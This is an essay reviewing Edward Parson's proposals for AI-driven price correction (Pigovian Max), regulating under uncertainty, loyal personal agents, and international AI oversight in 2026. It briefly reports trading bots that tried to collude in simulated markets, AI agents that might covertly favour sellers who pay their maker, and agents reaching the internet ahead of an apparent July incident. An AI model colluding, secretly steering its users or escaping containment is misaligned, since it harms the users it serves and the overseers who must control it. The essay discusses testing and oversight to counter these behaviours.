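Pigovian Max's most serious knowledge problem is estimating the harms it has to correct. Nobody buys and sells the smoke from a factory, so Max has no market price to start from. Andrei and Garlappi (2025) argue in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* that traditional Pigovian taxes falter under uncertainty and disagreement because they require precise knowledge of external costs. In the worked example, if the true harm is $20 and Max estimates $40, it blocks a trade worth $10 to society. If the true harm is $40 and Max estimates $20, it allows a trade that costs society $10.

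Parson replies that governments already estimate what people would pay for cleaner air or better health, using crude surveys and indirect evidence. Max could at worst copy their methods, and would probably improve on them. Alternatively, a legislature could cap total pollution and let Max find the tax that meets the cap. Someone would still have to choose the cap, but Max would not need to put a dollar value on the harm from pollution. This is a fair defence if the alternative is today's regulation, but it gives much less reason to trust Max with taxes far larger or more numerous than today's.

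There may also be ways to correct harms without a central tax-setter. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, proposes decentralised coordination in which AI agents make bargaining cheap. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who studied how people might bargain over harms. If the factory's neighbours had a right to refuse the smoke, their agents could demand at least $20 to accept it, which the buyer and seller could afford out of their $30. If the agents demanded at least $40, the buyer and seller couldn't afford it. The outcome matches Max's, and no official needs to know the numbers.

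Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a planned experiment in which AI agents would propose dinners and help attendees negotiate community decisions. Bargaining over a city's smog would be much harder, because millions of people would have to agree and each could exaggerate the harm.

### From taxing smoke to taxing grumpiness

Max could apply one adjustment to every sale of a product, or calculate a separate one for each buyer and seller. A single adjustment would usually be enough to correct externalities, because two identical pairs of boots do much the same harm. But Parson's surplus tax needs separate adjustments, and so does his idea of reducing inequality by charging poor buyers less and paying poor sellers more.

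Individual treatment also makes the danger of tyranny serious. Parson begins with a sympathetic case, in which some managers make their workers miserable and Max could treat the misery as a harm and tax the firm's products. But it is unclear what would then stop Max from penalising people who behave badly outside work. An "earnest social planner" might want to tax the grumpy, people with secret vices or members of an unpopular religion. Max could do this without the government arresting anyone, by raising the price of everything they bought and lowering the price of their labour.

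Calculating externalities doesn't protect against tyranny. If the people of a town dislike a neighbour's religion enough to pay to be rid of it, a measure of harm based on what people would pay counts their dislike as a harm, just as it counts smoke. Somebody has to decide, as a question of rights, which harms don't count.

Parson's sharpest critics were colleagues who had lived under the Soviet Union or similar governments, or whose families had. He took their criticism seriously but maintains that Pigovian Max, which resembles a system of sales taxes, could be compatible with a liberal democracy. He wants explanations of its decisions, independent review and compensation for errors. Limiting Max to one adjustment per product would probably do more to prevent persecution than any of these safeguards, though a hostile majority could still tax prayer books. That limit would also rule out the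 surplus tax and the help for poor buyers.

### Four numbers, and who sets them

Max also needs an objective function, and Parson wants citizens to choose it. He imagines a personal AI assistant, Mini-Max, that learns what each person would want on reflection and passes on only what the main system needs. Combining everyone's welfare then requires political choices, which he boils down to four parameters:

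- how much extra weight to give people who are badly off
- how much the future counts against the present
- how cautious to be when outcomes are uncertain
- how much material consumption counts against other goods, such as a healthy environment

A legislature could set the four numbers by statute and revise them periodically, or a jury of randomly chosen citizens could do it. Each number would have large effects. Suppose the harm in the worked example is $80 of damage in 50 years. If future harms shrink in value by 3 percent for each year of delay, this one counts as about $18 today and the trade goes ahead. At 1 percent, it counts as about $49 and the tax stops the trade. A single vote on this rate could therefore decide whether products with delayed harms are sold.

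Parson considers the biggest risk here to be capture, in which some group bends Max's goals to its own advantage. Max's job includes getting rid of rents, yet whoever influenced its goals could collect more rent than anyone in history. Limiting the political agenda to four broad numbers helps a little, because a company would struggle to get a special favour through a discount rate. But the harm done by a particular refinery isn't one of those numbers, so someone has to build a model to estimate it, and a small error could be worth millions to the refinery's owner.

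Parson admits that many technical and opaque steps lie between the four numbers and an actual price. He offers only vigilance, transparency and a way for people to challenge decisions that hurt them, which seems a weak defence against that much money. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, add that the AI may not be neutral, and mention trading bots that tried to collude in simulated stock markets. This objection applies to Pigovian Max as well as to a full planner, because a biased tax can favour someone even when the market sets the original price.

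### How a country might get there

A government could adopt Max all at once, perhaps during a major religious holiday when there is little business activity. Parson thinks this is very unlikely without an economic crisis. Voters would want proof that Max worked, which would take years of testing. Firms that profit from pollution or weak competition would oppose both the tests and the adoption of Max.

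Starting small seems easier. A country with many state-owned companies could try Max on them, or a religious community could use it for trade among its members. But if Max adds $20 to the price of a good and a shop in the next town doesn't, people will drive there to buy it. The group must therefore do most of its trade internally, or apply the same adjustments to goods that cross its border.

Or private companies could build Max-like systems until a few of them controlled much of the economy, and the public could then take the systems over. Parson calls this a revolutionary change, with the usual risk of violence. The systems might also serve the public less well than hoped, since a program built to predict what people will buy doesn't necessarily measure whether what they buy is good for them.

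Parson is more hopeful about Capital Max, a version limited to capital markets. It would supply money to firms, or adjust what they pay for it, according to their public effects as well as their expected profits. Index funds and trading programs already automate much investment, so he thinks the main change might be to the objective function. Capital Max wouldn't need to track what people buy, which removes much of the danger to personal liberty, but it would still have to estimate harms and resist capture. He suggests it could compete with Wall Street and even win, because it could exploit existing investors' biases and market power. But because it weighs public benefits, it will sometimes accept lower returns, and may need public money to stay in business.

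## What institutions and international responses does Parson propose?

Max would be a regulator with enormous reach, but Parson had earlier written advice for ordinary regulators. In the last part of *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he asks what they should do about a serious risk they don't yet understand, when the harm might occur while they wait to learn more.

### Regulating before the evidence is in

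Parson would have regulators start by taking speculation more seriously. They tend to want claims of harm to pass the tests that scientists apply to new findings, and claims about harms from uses nobody has invented yet can't pass those tests. Parson proposes risk assessments that ask how people might want to use a capability, trace how those uses could cause harm, and state how uncertain all this is, in numbers if possible. Regulators who assessed voice-copying software this way might have foreseen, before police had recorded any cases, that scammers could phone people and pose as a grandchild who needs money.

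Almost any technology looks alarming when people freely imagine what others will do with it. Parson hopes worst-case thinking won't take over. He wants explicit discussion of uncertainty to keep the speculation disciplined, but he doesn't work out how it would.

Regulators would then have to act on suspicion. They might step in early in a technology's development, restrict some research, or forbid certain uses in advance. Parson's example is gene editing. In 2016 hobbyists could buy a basic kit for about $200, and enthusiasts looked forward to thousands of people designing microbes at home. No agency can inspect thousands of homes, so he thought society could either limit dangerous capabilities before they spread or hope for the best. AI models that anyone can download present much the same choice, because the developer can't recall the copies.

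Rules written this early will often be wrong, so Parson wants regulators to be able to tighten, loosen or redraw them as they learn. He would also give expert agencies some power to decide which technologies and uses the rules cover. This would help with AI in particular, because if a developer changed a model until it fell just outside a rule, the agency could extend the rule to cover it without waiting for the legislature.

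The drawback is a shift of power from elected bodies to experts, which Parson calls real but incremental. Companies would need some way to appeal, and voters would find it harder to hold anyone responsible. Courts might also object. When Parson later considered letting an agency set Max's goals, he noted that the plan would have to survive a challenge under the American doctrine that limits how much lawmaking power Congress can delegate. He nevertheless saw his 2016 proposals as a middle way between regulation that looked increasingly ineffective and broad calls for bans.

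Rules like these may be easier to loosen than to tighten, because the industry welcomes looser rules, while tightening takes away something that firms and users have come to rely on. The Collingridge dilemma is that control tends to fail once people depend on a technology. Parson's proposal therefore works best if regulators begin strictly, and the main drawback is then that some useful research doesn't get done in the meantime.

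### AI that works for its users

Regulation of this kind can at best prevent harm. In *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* (2019), Parson, Lempert and colleagues asked what it would take for AI to make societies freer and more equal.

The six authors drew on history that they think is neglected. Early supporters of markets expected them to bring equality as well as liberty, since the alternative they knew was rule by aristocrats. Then industrial machinery made large-scale production profitable, and wealth became concentrated until antitrust laws, labour unions and charities partly restored the balance. The six wondered whether AI could help bring about the equality and liberty that those early supporters expected. They described a future they would like and reasoned backwards to what it would require, a method called backcasting.

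One requirement is that AI use robust decision-making, which looks for options that do acceptably well across many possible futures. Most automated systems instead look for the option with the highest score on a single measure. Suppose an AI must choose between one large hospital and several small clinics. On a scale of 100, the hospital scores 90 if the town grows and 20 if it shrinks, while the clinics score 65 and 60 respectively. If forecasters put the chance of growth at 70 percent, the hospital averages 69 and the clinics 63.5, so an ordinary system chooses the hospital. A robust system that rejects any plan scoring below 50 in either future chooses the clinics.

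The six were at least as interested in disagreement about values. One resident may care most about surgical results and another about the bus journey, and a robust system would look for a plan that both could accept. They call this hopeful speculation, because people had used the method widely in other fields but not in AI. Somebody must also decide what counts as acceptable. If the pass mark were 15 instead of 50, the hospital would pass too, and the method would no longer choose between the options.

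Another requirement is that AI serve the people who use it. The six imagine a personal agent that shops and negotiates for its user, rents out their car when they don't need it, explains their rights in a dispute with the authorities and advises them on politics. The agent would have to act for the user and never for its maker, even when it had to guess what the user wanted. They consider this very different from the assistants of 2019, whose makers had an interest in steering users and harvesting their information.

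A loyal agent could serve its user badly if it mistook their impulses for their interests. The six want it to act like a wise parent or a life coach, gently discouraging bad decisions but leaving the user the final say. If users can overrule it without effort, it won't stop them from doing things they will regret, but making it hard to overrule takes away some of their control over their own lives. Some users will also have harmful aims, so an agent asked to find a secluded spot would need to work out whether the user is planning a picnic or a murder.

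### Testing the agents of 2026

Agents of roughly this kind are now on sale. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's competing agent is Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

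How a company earns its money gives some indication of whom its agent will serve. Parson and colleagues ruled out advertising as a way to fund a faithful agent, but thought subscriptions might work. Subscriptions give OpenAI a reason to please its users, though it could still profit from their data or from deals with shops. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it has more to gain from influencing what people buy. These incentives don't show that Dots or Muse is disloyal.

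Users would struggle to find out whether an AI agent favours sellers who pay the company behind it. If an agent buys running shoes for $80 when another shop has the same pair for $76, its user sees only that the shoes have arrived and fit. The six authors point out that each user observes a small part of what such a system does and has almost no information about what it is optimising. An outside tester could learn more by sending the same request from several thousand accounts and checking whether the purchases lean towards paying sellers. Somebody would need the legal right to run such tests, or to inspect the agent's instructions and training.

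It would be harder to test whether an agent understands its user's interests. If it buys a treadmill because its user spent a gloomy January evening reading about fitness, whether the purchase served the user's interests may depend on whether the user is still using the treadmill in March.

Perfectly loyal agents would also cause problems when dealing with one another. Aggressive bargaining often wins a client more in a single deal but sours relations and leaves everyone worse off over time. The six therefore want agents to look for joint gains, deal fairly and avoid pushing costs onto people who aren't present. But an agent that holds back for the other side's sake is no longer serving only its client, who might replace it with a more aggressive one. The six accept that somebody would have to regulate the bargaining, and expect precise rules to be very hard to write.

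### Agents for groups and for the state

An AI might also act for a group with a shared interest, such as ride-share drivers. Suppose a passenger pays $20. The driver gets $14 and the company keeps $6, although running the service costs it only $2. An agent working for the drivers could charge $18, spend $2 on running the service and pay the driver $16. Driver and passenger would each be $2 better off, and the company would lose its $4 of rent.

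But members of a group want different things. Full-time drivers might like the agent to limit how many people can drive on a Friday night, when part-timers want to work. The agent would need to know what everyone wants and have a defensible way to divide the gains, and the six admit that this would be hard.

They also imagine AI running a whole enterprise, such as a bus network or a housing development, perhaps one that owns itself. The enterprise can't adapt to new conditions if nobody can change its goals, but if it can change them itself, it might move into an unrelated business, such as a bus network producing adult films. The six expect some of these enterprises to fail, and cite UCLA law professor Dan Bussell's argument that they may need a new kind of bankruptcy court.

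At the level of the state, an administrative AI would do some of the work of a regulatory agency. Citizens would debate the broad aims, set the weights in its objective function, and adjust them after seeing the results. A city might use one to assign housing inspectors, give dangerous wiring the most weight, find after a year that too few inspectors were being sent to damp homes, and change the weights. The six think this would separate democratic goal-setting from technical work more clearly than present administrative law does. Parson followed the same pattern in *Max*, where citizens control four numbers.

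But a city may prefer to leave some priorities vague. A council can say it cares about both safe and affordable homes, but an AI must be told how many evictions it may cause to remove one dangerous boiler, and voting on that number may leave lasting resentment among residents. The six recognise that ambiguity sometimes holds a society together. They also worry that people who leave such judgements to AI will lose both the skill of making them and the sense that it is their duty to do so.

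Setting the weights well depends on good public debate, so the six suggest using AI as a moderator that gives a wider audience to people who argue civilly. They recognize that this raises free speech questions and that partisans would try to capture the system. Another problem is that what seems moderate depends on what people are used to. Many Americans in the 1830s thought abolitionists were dangerous extremists, and a moderator trained on the manners of the time might have reduced their audience.

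### Who would pay for it?

All these systems would take money or power from organisations that have it now. The six expect determined opposition, and they doubt that a project designed not to make anyone rich can attract enough capital. They mention OpenAI, which had recently adopted a for-profit structure because it couldn't raise enough as a non-profit.

They plan to begin with products that collect the largest rents or attract the most complaints, and to rely at first on donations, crowdfunding and open-source volunteers. The project would invite technology company employees, who had been protesting against their employers' narrow self-interest, to contribute their own money and skills. Later it might support itself through subscriptions, openly disclosed fees or membership of a co-operative.

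An incumbent could respond by selling at a loss. In the ride-share example, the company could cut its fare to $15, lose $1 on every ride until the drivers' agent ran out of money, and then raise the fare again. Even if the new systems won, investors might gradually change them to serve the investors' own purposes.

One of the paper's odder proposals would use investors' impatience. An AI business would compete as hard as it could for a few years, protected by strong intellectual property rights, under a binding commitment to give its technology to the public afterwards. This would require a new kind of patent or copyright whose expiry nobody could contest. But by the time the protection was due to expire, the business would have a lot of money to spend on persuading legislators to extend it.

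The six describe their programme as incomplete and the result of only two days of discussion. They propose mainly private action, but list a few possible government measures, such as giving people property rights in their data, limiting how much data one company can hold, and enforcing antitrust law more firmly.

*Max* ends by asking for much more. Companies now decide what to develop, and later work builds on it. If developers spend 20 years learning to predict purchases, the data and methods for measuring welfare may not exist when a government wants them. Private control would then have closed off public uses of AI without anyone choosing this. Parson says the severity of this risk depends on how easily people can adapt commercial tools to public purposes, which he considers deeply uncertain.

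He therefore calls for large, early investment in AI built for broad public benefit, and suggests this may be the most radical proposal in the paper. He doesn't name a funder, but the sums and purposes suggest he means governments. Elsewhere in *Max* he mentions that they could develop and test such a system through their own purchasing, as they often do to support new environmental technology. He also warns them against judging the investment by how well local companies do or how many graduates find jobs in technology, because neither is the same as public benefit.

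Private spending has since grown very large. For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together that is as much as $740 billion, though not all of it is for AI. A government that put $7 billion a year into public-benefit AI would be spending about 1 percent as much.

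These figures strengthen Parson's worry about who is directing the technology. They also suggest that the time for early investment has partly passed, and that no public programme could rebuild everything the companies have built. Parson doesn't ask for that, since he sees no point in reinventing tools that serve both purposes. A public programme could adapt commercial models and spend its money on what companies neglect, such as estimating the harm from a particular refinery or checking whether agents serve their users. It would still have to ensure that a borrowed system doesn't favour its developer's interests, a problem the six raised in 2019.

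### Beyond one country

Parson has proposed little about how countries should govern AI together. Neither his 2016 article nor the 2019 paper with Lempert suggests a treaty or an international body. In the 2019 paper, Parson and his co-authors consider where their programme might first take hold. One possibility is the European social democracies, which already led on data and privacy policy. Another is large developing countries with strong technology sectors, which could offer a big home market. These countries would probably welcome AI that reduced inequality between countries, but perhaps not within them. Parson and his co-authors also worry that a hostile government might secretly support the new systems at the start to bias or undermine them.

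In *Max*, Parson compares the adjustments Max would make at a border to the import charges proposed for countries that tax greenhouse gases. Such charges protect one country's system from its neighbours without requiring them to co-operate.

Parson did co-organise an international meeting. In Amii's *UCLA professor & co-organizer talks first Summer Institute*, he recalls learning during a sabbatical in Canada that the research organisation CIFAR wanted to extend its support for AI from technical questions to social and regulatory ones. The resulting institute in Edmonton brought together 80 researchers, professionals and students in July 2019. After a day of expert briefings, the participants proposed twelve projects and chose eight to work on. In their introduction to the results, Parson and colleagues call understanding AI's effects a long-term task, even one for several generations. Gary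 Marchant gave a briefing on the limits of binding law and the alternatives to it, including international ones, so those ideas shouldn't be credited to Parson.

Too little of Parson's later thinking is public to tell whether the progress of AI since 2020 has changed his mind. He discussed regulation and the longer-term consequences of AI on the podcast Artificial Intelligence and You, but the description of the second part of the interview mentions no international proposal.

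Parson's distinction between knowledge and control still helps in judging other proposals. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

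The alerts would improve knowledge. If OpenAI had warned others in late May that its agents were reaching the internet, Hugging Face might have been better prepared in July. The Paris Call does much less to increase control, because the signatories decide for themselves when testing is appropriate, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Overseers could supply some of the missing control if governments let them inspect AI companies and act on what they found. By Parson's 2016 reasoning, overseers should also be able to revise the rules without reopening the whole agreement, because a definition of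 dangerous AI agreed in 2027 could be out of date before countries ratify it. Governments may well refuse, because each would have to obey later rules it had never approved.
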